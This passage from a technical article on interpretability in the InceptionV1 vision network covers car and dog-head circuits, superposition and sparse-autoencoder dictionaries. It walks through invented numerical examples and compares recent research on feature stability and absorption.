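But neither case involves an object, and the grids are readable because the neurons in both cases mostly do one thing. An arc of positive weights means "curve from shorter curves" because the neurons at both ends respond to curves and little else. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) named superposition as the central obstacle to this kind of work. The difficulty starts in mixed3b, the same layer as the ten curve detectors. Many other neurons there respond to some part of an animal's body and to a variety of unrelated things, so an equally tidy grid of weights into one of them would be much harder to interpret.

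## Reading the weights: car and dog-head detectors built from parts

Neuron 4c:447 responds to cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues read its weights much as they read those of the curve detectors. Its strongest inputs come from three neurons in the previous layer, mixed4b, which respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The window neuron excites the car neuron at the top of the grid of weights and the wheel neuron excites it at the bottom, roughly matching where these parts are on a car.

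*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists 491, 237 and 373 as the three mixed4b neurons with the largest weights to the car neuron. OpenAI's page introducing Microscope, its public collection of neuron visualizations, identifies 4b:237 as the window detector and 4b:373 as the wheel detector, which leaves 4b:491 as the car body detector.

In his 2023 talk, Olah compared this circuit to a line of code that defines a car in terms of windows, wheels and a car body. In this comparison, the weights are the code, and the optimized images in the diagrams are only variable names, easier to remember than "4c:447".

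### A small car detector with invented numbers

Suppose a car detector has one 3×3 grid of weights from a window neuron and another from a wheel neuron. The numbers in this example are invented.

$$W_{\text{window}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-2&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_{\text{wheel}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\2&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The constant is −3. An upright car activates the window neuron at strength 1 along the whole top row, and the wheel neuron at strength 1 in the two bottom corners. The detector's totals and outputs for three pictures are:

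| Picture | From windows | From wheels | Constant | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | +4 | +4 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Upside-down car | −4 | −2 | −3 | −9 | 0 |
| Wheels alone, at the bottom | 0 | +4 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The upside-down car contains the same parts as the upright one, but each part falls on negative weights. Wheels alone produce a weak response, so this detector would also respond a little to a cart. With a constant of −5, the wheels alone would give zero and the upright car would still give 3. The constant therefore determines how much of the car must appear in the positions set by the grids.

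The table covers only the position at the centre of the car. Two positions below the centre of the upside-down car, the windows fall in the top row of the grid and the wheels fall outside it, so the total is 4 − 3 = 1. The upside-down car therefore produces a weak response, but not at its centre.

Strong evidence for one part can also make up for the absence of another. If the window neuron had a strength of 2 along the top row and there were no wheels, the total would be 8 − 3 = 5, the same as for a complete car. No single weighted sum can strictly require both parts. A diagram with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom therefore isn't enough to tell whether the real neuron, 4c:447, needs both. That also depends on the constant and on how active the part detectors usually are, which is one reason to test such networks on scrambled images.

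### How far the weights support the car circuit

The best evidence that 4c:447 detects cars from their parts is the spatial arrangement of its weights. If it were responding to a texture common on cars, such as shiny paint, its weights from any one neuron would have little reason to differ between the top and bottom rows. The labels "window" and "wheel" come from images that activate the two mixed4b neurons, and those images carry no information about how the car neuron uses those neurons. If the labels were wrong, the positive weights would be unlikely to fall exactly where windows and wheels belong.

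The rest of the evidence for the car detector is more limited than the evidence for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues support the car label with optimized images and weights. They do not report testing the neuron on drawn cars with controlled changes, having a blind labeller re-examine the images, or building a replica with handwritten weights. The car detector is also one of only three circuits they chose as illustrations. They had expected a mess and were surprised by how much structure they found, but three good examples are little evidence of how many of the network's object detectors are this orderly.

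Hamblin and colleagues criticize the car circuit, starting with the choice of connections. The diagram shows only three of the 512 channels in layer mixed4b. Those three have the largest weights, but the smaller weights of the other 509 could add up to more.

*Visualizing Weights* offers a partial answer. At each offset $(i,j)$ in the grid, the car neuron has one weight for every channel of mixed4b, and this list of weights is itself a direction in that layer:

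$$d^{(i,j)}_c=W_{447,c}(i,j)$$

Voss and colleagues optimized an image for each of these directions and laid the images out in the shape of the grid. They broadly show windows above wheels. Every channel contributes to every image, so this result doesn't depend on anyone's choice of three neurons. Voss and colleagues point out that if the weights at one position favour two very different things, a single image can't show both.

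Hamblin and colleagues also ask how much of the car neuron's behaviour would survive if only the three connections remained. Olah and colleagues don't measure this. They argue that circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, but they report no such edit for the car circuit. They didn't silence the wheel neuron to see whether the response to cars fell, or check that the response to other objects stayed the same. An automatic method by Rajaram and colleagues later recovered the same four neurons, but it also found other car-selective neurons in every layer it covered, so the published circuit is at most one part of how the network detects cars.

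Explaining the car detector by its windows, wheels and car body leaves the wheel detector itself to be explained. Olah's answer in the 2023 talk was to keep going back a layer until the explanation reaches the pixels, which he admitted is a lot of work. For wheels, much of that path has already been traced. The curve circuits lead to circle detectors in mixed4a, one layer before the wheel neuron, and circles are an obvious ingredient for a wheel. But *Zoom In* doesn't trace the connection from the circle detectors to the wheel neuron.

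### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit is longer than the car circuit and handles a problem that doesn't arise in the car example. A dog in a photograph may face left or right, so its snout may be on either side of its head. A detector with a fixed grid of weights for eyes, snout and fur would work for one direction and fail for the other.

The circuit runs over four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. For three of them, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Neurons at the end of the circuit take positive input from both and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The network detects each case separately and then combines them, a pattern Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases."

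The individual weights also fit the anatomy. Part of the way along, each pathway has a neuron that responds to a head joined to a neck. The right-facing head detector excites the right-facing version of this neuron only from the right side of the grid, where the head of a right-facing dog would be. The left-facing pair has the same weights flipped. With $i$ as the horizontal offset, the relation is

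$$W_{\text{right}}(i,j)=W_{\text{left}}(-i,\,j)$$

at least approximately. This is the mirror-image version of the rule for rotated curve detectors, except that a square grid can match any flip exactly. In their study of equivariance, Olah and colleagues report that rotated copies become less prominent in the middle layers and flipped pairs become common. Presumably this is because dogs in photographs face both ways but are seldom upside down.

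In the final step, the direction-free neuron combines the left-facing and right-facing head detectors so that the snouts line up. The snout of a left-facing head is to the left of the head's centre, so the head has to sit slightly to the right for the snout to land in the middle of the grid. A right-facing head has to sit slightly to the left. In the neuron's weights, the regions that take input from the two detectors therefore extend from the centre in different directions. If the neuron responded to either head anywhere in its window, the two regions would look alike.

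The mutual inhibition has a further effect, which a simplified calculation makes clear. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence at one spot for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence in full, the neuron that adds them up receives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r)+\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l)=|l-r|$$

This is the same identity that makes complex Gabors respond to an edge whichever side is darker. Here, strong evidence for only one direction gives a strong response, while equal evidence for both gives none. Olah and colleagues remark that the circuit has some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The effect depends on how strong the inhibition is. If each pathway subtracted only half of the other's evidence, $l=r=1$ would give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as a single head. Inhibition of either strength seems useful for a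 dog detector, because a real head faces one way, and a patch that looks equally like both is more likely to be a jumble of fur and eyes.

Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training could produce this circuit. The network could have detected dogs facing either way far more easily by responding to any mixture of eyes, fur and snout, regardless of their positions. The two pathways are evidence against the view that these networks mostly detect textures, which would predict that simpler method. They don't rule it out entirely, because Olah and colleagues note that some parts of heads also influence the later head detectors directly, bypassing the left and right pathways. The network may therefore use both methods, and the diagram doesn't show how much it relies on each.

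In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector from the network caused it to misclassify animals facing right. The car circuit lacks this kind of evidence. If the neuron had only duplicated information carried by its neighbours, removing it should have made little difference. A full test would also check that classification of left-facing animals is unaffected and that removing an unrelated neuron causes fewer errors.

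Olah and colleagues planned an article that would analyse the dog-head circuit in depth and test it by editing the weights. Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In* and its follow-ups, lists nine articles in the series. Three cover curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and the curve circuits, but none focuses on dog heads or cars. A short program can draw thousands of curves at known angles, but controlled pictures of dogs are harder to make, and Olah and colleagues suggest using something like a 3D model of a dog's head. They consider reading the weights an easier way to study high-level neurons, because a grid of weights takes no more effort to read for a dog detector than for a curve detector.

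A detector for a whole dog can be part of a larger detector, just as a wheel detector can be part of a car detector. InceptionV1 has two neurons that respond to a person beside an animal, one for each left-right order. Human detectors excite each neuron on the side of the grid where the person should be and inhibit it on the other side. A group of other neurons, mostly dog detectors, has the reverse pattern.

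### Cars among the dog neurons

Olah and colleagues found that the dedicated car neuron in mixed4c connects strongly to several neurons in mixed4d that seem mainly to detect dogs, among them units 241, 277 and 417. The network spreads its clean car feature across these neurons, although the natural next step would have been a better car neuron in mixed4d, just as full curve detectors follow early ones.

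In mixed4c, the network has already separated cars from dogs, at least in one car-detecting neuron, and it mixes them only afterwards. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" takes this as evidence that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", rather than the result of a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. It explains the mixing as superposition, which would free neurons for more important tasks.

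A small example with invented numbers shows how a later layer could still tell cars from dogs. Take two neurons, $x_1$ for one breed of dog and $x_2$ for another, and let a car activate both at strength 1. Two neurons now hold three features. Three neurons in the next layer can recover them:

$$\text{car}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\quad \text{breed 1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad \text{breed 2}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

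A car gives $(x_1,x_2)=(1,1)$, so the first formula gives 1 and the other two give 0. A dog of the first breed gives $(1,0)$, and only the second formula is positive. The formulas give wrong values when features overlap. A car and a dog of the first breed in the same spot give $(2,1)$, and the car comes out at twice its real strength. Two dogs of different breeds in the same spot give $(1,1)$, the same values as a car, so the next layer detects a car and misses both dogs. The arrangement works well only if such overlaps are rare. Dogs and cars can appear in the same image, but they overlap only when both fall within the patch that one position covers.

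In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues later studied a model simple enough for them to fully understand its polysemantic neurons. According to Olah's 2023 summary, the model stores only as many features as it has dimensions when every feature is always present. As features become rarer, it stores more, up to five in two dimensions, and it can compute with features stored this way. Olah suspects that in real networks, neurons with one clear meaning represent especially common or important features, while rarer and less important features share neurons.

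That fits dogs well, since ImageNet's categories include a hundred or so breeds. It fits cars less well, because they have a dedicated neuron in mixed4c but not in the next layer, mixed4d, which is slightly larger (528 channels against 512). Presumably mixed4d has to represent more kinds of dogs and other animals and has less capacity to spare, but *Zoom In* doesn't measure this.

The evidence for superposition here is also less direct than the explanation suggests. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says more cautiously that the car neuron seems to connect to many polysemantic neurons, including putative dog detectors. Strong weights from a car neuron to dog neurons show that cars activate the dog neurons. For superposition, later layers must also be able to recover the information about cars, as in the toy example, and Olah and colleagues don't trace that step.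 Without it, the dog neurons could just be poorly tuned, and their stray activation from cars may persist because it seldom causes a wrong answer. The network does classify minivans and sports cars, so some information about cars reaches the output, but it could get there through other neurons.

### Twenty-five connections in one weight

Whatever the cause, the weights can no longer be read this way once neurons mix several meanings. The car neuron's weights made sense because the neurons at both ends had one meaning each. Tracing the car beyond mixed4c fails because, as Olah and colleagues explain, a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 connections, which can't be considered individually.

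In the toy example, the weights from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the later car neuron are both +1. A researcher who labels $x_1$ by its main meaning and reads its weight alone would conclude that the network treats a breed of dog as evidence for cars. Reading both weights together with the constant shows that one active neuron means a dog and two mean a car. The weight of −1 from $x_2$ to the neuron for the first breed does rule out one breed when the other is present, as it appears to, but it also prevents the network from mistaking cars for dogs.

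The real network contains a harder case. Neuron 4e:55, in the layer after mixed4d, responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. If a mixed4d neuron for dogs and cars has a positive weight to it, that weight has six possible readings. For example, it could plausibly connect cars to car fronts, or treat a dog's furry face as some evidence for a cat's face. The number of possible readings grows with every layer, so a path through three neurons with five meanings each has 125.

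Only part of the car circuit can be traced clearly. The window and wheel detectors that feed 4c:447 are one layer back. Between 4c:447 and the scores for minivans and sports cars, however, is a group of polysemantic neurons, whose individual weights no longer have clear meanings. Olah and colleagues note that researchers can still list the cases in which such a neuron responds and reason about its circuits to some extent, but they call polysemantic neurons a major challenge for the whole programme.

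The problem may be worse than it appears from the known polysemantic neurons. In his 2020 talk, Olah raised the open question of whether some features stay hidden because they are always a small part of many neurons. The car feature was visible in mixed4d only because it had its own neuron one layer earlier and someone followed that neuron's weights. A feature that shared neurons from the start would have no such neuron to trace, so researchers who catalogued the network neuron by neuron could miss it.

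Olah and colleagues hoped for one of two remedies. The first is to train networks that don't form polysemantic neurons, which would leave existing networks such as InceptionV1 unchanged. The second is to "unfold" a trained network, turning its polysemantic neurons into a larger number of features with one meaning each. In his 2023 talk, Olah described the original network as behaving like a larger network with sparser activity that has been folded into fewer neurons. In 2020 the closest research was on disentangling representations, but it mostly dealt with generative models and with features that researchers already knew about, whereas nobody had a list of the features to look for in mixed4d.

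## Dictionaries trained on activations: what they find that single neurons miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could in principle recover the car feature spread across mixed4d's dog neurons, but the result would be hard to check without a list of the features in that layer. Gorton therefore started with the first five layers of InceptionV1, which other researchers had already catalogued, and focused mostly on the curve detectors, the best-understood family of neurons in those layers.

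### Training dictionaries on the early layers

Gorton trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer from conv2d0 to mixed3b. The dictionaries had two entries per neuron in conv2d0, four in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight in mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Training took about 500 passes over the shuffled data and processed 5 billion activations in total.

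Most positions in a photograph, such as those in the background, produce small activations. To avoid using computation on them, Gorton sampled ten of the 784 positions in a 28×28 layer in proportion to the size of their activations. This also seemed to leave fewer dictionary entries permanently inactive. However, it gives weak responses less influence on the dictionary, and they were already the hardest part of a curve neuron's behaviour to explain.

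Gorton also saved computation by training on only one branch in each of the last two layers, the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. This assumed that the network would place each feature in the branch whose window size suited it best. Gorton later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b and found that the assumption was often wrong. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch, some had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the shortcut probably did them little harm, but it is riskier for other features. The dictionaries that Bozoukov trained on the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c have the same limitation.

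### Features that no single neuron shows

Feature 196 in Gorton's dictionary for conv2d1 responds to a gradual change in brightness. The OpenAI team had tried and failed to categorize the neuron that contributes most to it, number 44. The dictionary separates this neuron's activity into several features, including brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabors, and the neuron looks confusing because it contributes to all of them.

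Neuron 376 in mixed3b, a milder case, responds to the boundaries of objects, with a preference for fur on one side. The dictionary appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. This could matter for composition, because a car detector could use the general feature and a dog detector the fur-specific one, but the weight from neuron 376 to a later neuron doesn't show which feature the later neuron is using.

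Gorton also showed the dictionary features the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI team had used on the ten curve neurons. Some features closely matched known neurons, and others responded most strongly at orientations between the neurons' peaks.

Here is how a direction can have a peak that none of its neurons has. Suppose neuron A prefers curves at 0° and neuron B prefers curves at 40°, and a dictionary entry weights both equally, with invented activations:

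| Orientation of curve | Neuron A | Neuron B | (A + B)/√2 | After subtracting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 20° | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 40° | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

The entry responds almost twice as strongly at 20° as at either neuron's preferred angle. The two neurons' activations together were already enough to determine that the curve was at 20°, but neither was enough alone.

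The new detectors show that the layer represents the missing orientations, but they are less convincing as evidence that the network has a separate detector for each one. In the example, other weights could put the peak at 10° or 25°, and a dictionary with eight entries per neuron is large enough to include many such features.

### The double curve neuron

Gorton's third finding is the most direct test of whether an SAE can separate a polysemantic neuron's responses into different features. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, so it may be an example of superposition. Of the three dictionary features with the largest weights on it, two are ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, but the third is another double curve detector.

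Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the two single curve features rose.

A small calculation shows why a penalty would have this effect. Suppose a left curve activates neuron 359 and a second neuron, while a right curve activates neuron 359 and a third. Listing the neurons in that order, the two activation vectors are $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. An SAE can represent the left curve in two ways:

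$$(1,1,0)=\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(1,1,0)=1\cdot(1,0,0)+1\cdot(0,1,0)$$

The first reconstruction uses one entry, a clean left-curve feature, at a strength of about 1.41. The second uses two entries with a total strength of 2, and one of them is a double curve feature that responds to neuron 359 alone. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the clean feature incurs a smaller penalty. When the penalty is weak, its effect is small compared with that of other errors, and some of the double curve feature can remain after training.

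This supports Gorton's suspicion, but the experiment covered only three penalty settings for one neuron. A stronger penalty also pushes any SAE towards using fewer entries, whether or not the network is organized that way.

Gorton presents all three findings as examples and says they seem representative, but that the paper doesn't try to show this systematically. The paper doesn't report what fraction of the 768 entries for the 5×5 branch have a clear meaning, or how that compares with the 96 neurons. To find out, someone would have to rate a random sample of both.

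### One dictionary for all rotations

An ordinary SAE learns curve features separately and doesn't identify them as rotated copies of each other. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) modifies the training task so that the dictionary also captures how activations change when the image rotates.

A crosscoder is an SAE whose entries reconstruct several sets of activations at once, for example from different layers. Gorton's version reconstructs mixed3b's activations for 32 transformed copies of the same image: 16 rotations, and the same 16 with the image also flipped. The encoder receives only the activations for the original image $I$, and the decoder must predict the activations for every transformation $g$:

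$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,\mathbf a(I)+\mathbf b_e\big),\qquad \mathbf a(gI)\approx \mathbf b_g+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i^{(g)}$$

Each entry therefore has 32 directions instead of one. The rotations are 22.5 degrees apart, so if one entry responds to a curve and another to the same curve turned by 90 degrees, shifting one entry's list of directions by four places should make the two lists match. To compare two entries, Gorton tried all 32 rearrangements and kept the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

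When Gorton plotted the entries by this measure, they formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had earlier sorted by hand. One cluster, of "divots and corners", ran from angular shapes to curved ones. The directions inside each entry also show its symmetry. They repeat only after a full turn for a curve feature, but after half a turn for feature 295, which responds to lines, as expected for a line.

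An ordinary SAE trained on the same layer gave much less distinct families, but Gorton judged this by eye from two-dimensional plots that use different measures of distance. Only in the crosscoder's plot do rotated copies count as close together by definition, so part of the improvement may come from the measure rather than the dictionary.

The crosscoder also keeps a separate entry for each orientation and groups them only afterwards. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the sparsest dictionary will always learn one entry for every rotated version of a feature. They trained small networks to compress synthetic images of simple shapes, then looked for a single matrix that would turn an image's activations into those for the same image rotated by 90 degrees. The matrix they found explained 98.7% of the variance in the rotated activations.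 They used it to build an SAE that uses the same entries at every rotation. Classifiers identified shapes, positions and orientations better from its reconstructions than from an ordinary SAE's, but it was generally worse at combining accurate reconstruction with sparsity. The study used only tiny networks and quarter turns. Still, if one matrix can rotate all the activations, orientation seems more like a position that changes as the image turns than a list of separate features.

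### Curve features as slices of a loop

As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the activations in InceptionV1's curve-detector layer change smoothly and return to where they started, tracing a closed loop in activation space. Such a smooth curve or surface is called a manifold. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the curve neurons all read from this one loop and that Gorton's curve features are slices of it.

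An ordinary SAE would divide the loop into slices even if the loop were perfectly continuous. If 12 entries are evenly spaced around a unit circle and only one may be active at a time, the worst-placed point is 15 degrees from the nearest entry, which leaves $\sin^2 15^\circ$, or 6.7%, of its squared length unexplained. With 24 entries, this drops to 1.7%. Adding entries always reduces this error, so nothing in the data indicates the right number of curve features.

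Four entries, one for each direction along two axes, could reconstruct every point exactly. Their total strength would be $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, which reaches 1.41 halfway between the axes. An entry pointing at the curve's position needs a strength of only 1, so the sparsity penalty favours many entries that each cover a small slice of angles over a few shared axes.

Fel and colleagues' alternative, a block-sparse featurizer, groups the directions of the dictionary into blocks and applies the sparsity rule to whole blocks:

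$$\mathbf x\approx\sum_{g\in S}\mathbf z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, $\mathbf z_g$ is a list of $b$ numbers, and $S$ is the set of the $k$ blocks with the longest $\mathbf z_g$. The length of $\mathbf z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction indicates which version is present, which for a curve would be its orientation. The numbers may be negative, because otherwise a block could cover only a wedge of its space and might miss part of the loop. In the variant that Fel and colleagues used on InceptionV1, the directions in a block are at right angles to each other and the encoder reuses them, so $\mathbf z_g=\gamma\,\mathbf x D_g^{\top}$ with one learned scale $\gamma$ for all blocks.

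They first tested the method on artificial activations whose features were known. They placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them single directions and half shapes such as circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of four features. For each feature, they found the block that best predicted when it was present, then scored the method by how much of the feature's variance that block alone could reconstruct.

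The three types of block-sparse featurizer scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where the best achievable score was about 0.99. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.53, although Fel and colleagues let it use as many of its best-fitting entries as each feature had dimensions. If a two-dimensional circle were spread over 12 entries, for example, the score would count only two of them. The SAE may therefore have kept the information but scattered it over too many entries, which would make it hard for a person to interpret. The artificial data also fit the block method's assumptions exactly, so the result shows that the method works when features are manifolds but doesn't show whether features in a real network are manifolds.

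Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe real activations. Blocks save bits because naming a block names all its directions at once. With ten blocks of three directions each, specifying which two blocks are active takes 5.5 bits, since there are 45 possible pairs. Specifying any six of the 30 directions separately takes 19.2 bits. On DINOv3, a recent vision model that, unlike InceptionV1, is not a convolutional network, the variant with directions at right angles gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. Another variant did best with one to three directions per block, where a block size of one is equivalent to an ordinary dictionary. Fel and colleagues say the differences near the best size are small and only the overall trend is reliable.

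### The InceptionV1 experiment

For InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 directions, far more than are needed to represent a circle. They then recorded one block's output for curves drawn at 1,800 orientations. The block was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop, whereas each neuron or SAE feature had covered only a narrow wedge of it.

They also split the block's response into Fourier harmonics, which are waves that complete a whole number of cycles in a full turn. The first harmonic completes one cycle and distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. Together, these three harmonics accounted for 89% of the variance in the response.

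Harmonics can describe any repeating signal, so the higher ones might have come from noise. To check, Fel and colleagues replaced everything except the first harmonic with random noise of equal total energy and passed the result through the same block. The first three rows of the table give their results as percentages of variance. The last row is a comparison calculation, explained below.

| Signal | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
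|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Response recovered by the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Evenly spaced bell-shaped detectors | 52 | 31 | 13 | 4 |

The second and third harmonics are clearly real. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun connect the second to an older observation that some curve neurons respond again after a 180-degree rotation.

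The harmonics do not show whether the network has one curve feature or many. Suppose it had separate detectors evenly spaced around the circle, each with a bell-shaped response of standard deviation $\sigma$ in radians. The variance in harmonic $n$ would then be proportional to $e^{-n^2\sigma^2}$. A standard deviation of 24 degrees gives the last row of the table, which is not far from the network's own response. Separate detectors would therefore also produce higher harmonics, so noise was too weak an alternative to compare against.

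The two descriptions may be compatible, because ten curve neurons and one curve manifold can describe the same activity. The loop consists of the neurons' activations, so the neurons "read from" it only in the sense that each neuron's activation is one coordinate of the layer's position on the loop. The block's advantage is that it keeps related orientations together, so a person doesn't have to decide where one curve feature ends and the next begins.

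The better description for tracing how the network builds shapes depends on how later neurons use curves. A circle detector in mixed4a needs a different orientation at each point around its rim, so it has to pick out a narrow range of angles. With only the first harmonic, its narrowest possible response is shaped like $\cos\theta$, which takes 60 degrees to fall to half its peak. Adding the second and third harmonics in equal amounts cuts this to about 28 degrees. Slices of the loop are useful units for such a neuron, while the whole loop would be more natural for a neuron that responds to any curve. Fel and colleagues did not test which of these the later layers of InceptionV1 use, and they did not change the network's activations in their curve experiment.

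### Different seeds, different features

Slicing is more of a concern because SAEs trained on the same activations can slice them differently, at least in language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and found that 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of breaking up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

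Dictionaries trained on vision models also vary between runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) matched the entries of dictionaries from different runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. On DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, the average was 0.54 for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active entries and 0.71 for SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the kind Gorton used. Paulo and Belrose also found the penalty version more stable, though other researchers have reported the opposite for some language models. Gorton's paper doesn't compare seeds. Its only hint of stability is that similar features for neuron 359 appeared in all three SAEs, each trained with a different penalty.

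To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues required each entry to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. They grouped the training activations into 32,000 clusters and built the entries from the clusters' centres. This raised the score on DINOv2 to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction.

The improvement seemed to solve the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced it to how the runs began. The cluster centres were the same for every seed, and each run started with those centres as its dictionary. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training and had only to avoid drifting apart. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary SAE the same starting point and measured the distance between the final dictionaries of two runs, where lower means more similar:

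| Type of SAE | DINOv2 (images of rabbits) | Pythia-160m (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most stable in both cases, so the averaging rule was not needed for stability. However, agreement between runs is evidence for a feature only if the runs could have disagreed. When two archetypal SAEs for Pythia were given different random starts, they were still about twice as far apart after 50 million tokens (pieces of text) as two ordinary SAEs. The experiments used one set of hyperparameters and only one category of image, so the rule may help elsewhere. It may also have benefits besides stability. When Fel and colleagues showed ResNet, a convolutional network, collages of known objects, archetypal entries identified the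 objects with 96% accuracy, compared with 82% for an ordinary dictionary.

Another reply is that the features that change from seed to seed may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to allow for how rarely they are active.

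The unstable features also tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs had found the same structure but divided it differently. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, predict this for manifolds, since a manifold can be sliced in many equally good ways. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, they found a messy mixture of narrow slices and broadly shared directions. For example, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a temperature manifold with a feature for cold weather at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

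The curve loop in InceptionV1 may behave in the same way, with the slices falling at different angles for different seeds. But the evidence from GPT-2 is only suggestive, because the region containing the unstable features took up around 60% of the available dimensions. Agreement about a region that large is much less specific than agreement about a single loop.

### Splitting, absorption and atomic features

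A broad feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrower features in a larger dictionary. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stops responding to some of the examples it should cover because a more specific feature responds to them instead.

The calculation for the double curve neuron shows how a sparsity penalty can cause absorption. Suppose the network has one direction for wheels and another, at right angles to it, for the details of truck wheels. A truck wheel activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2, but a single entry combining the two directions would activate at only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours an SAE in which the general wheel feature doesn't activate on truck wheels, even though the network represents them as wheels. The penalty that removed the false double curve feature would thus hide a real feature here, and a researcher tracing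 the parts of a truck detector might conclude that it doesn't use the wheel feature.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an example from a model that turns text into vectors. In a dictionary with 512 features, one feature responded to 96% of the examples beginning with "ab" and to most of the other "a" examples they tested. In a dictionary with 2,048 features, the closest feature responded to only 24% of the "ab" examples. A separate "ab" feature, whose direction included some of the general "a" direction, responded to most of the rest instead.

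They nevertheless argue that such models are built from a fixed set of atomic features. Their main theorem assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must then use at least twice as many entries for some activations. Peng and colleagues compare such a dictionary to a vocabulary with a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk. The vocabulary has one fewer word, but describing a tree on its own takes two words, one of them meaning "without a sidewalk".

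A second theorem predicts that, given enough active entries, small dictionaries recover the most common atomic features, and larger ones keep these and add rarer features. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Some general features split at intermediate sizes but returned in the largest dictionaries, as the theory predicts. The splitting disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active entries as the largest, which suggests that it comes mainly from too strict a limit on active entries.

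In these tests, two features matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, the same threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues used. At that threshold, projecting one direction onto the other keeps about half of its squared length, so some matched features may differ noticeably.

According to the theory, an SAE can't separate two features that always occur together. In an early layer, a wheel and a window usually fall at different positions, so they are easy to tell apart. In a later layer, one position may cover a whole car, and an SAE would need enough training images of one part without the other, such as bicycles or houses, to keep the two separate. With too few of these images, a single "car" entry may give a lower training loss, even if the network represents the parts separately.

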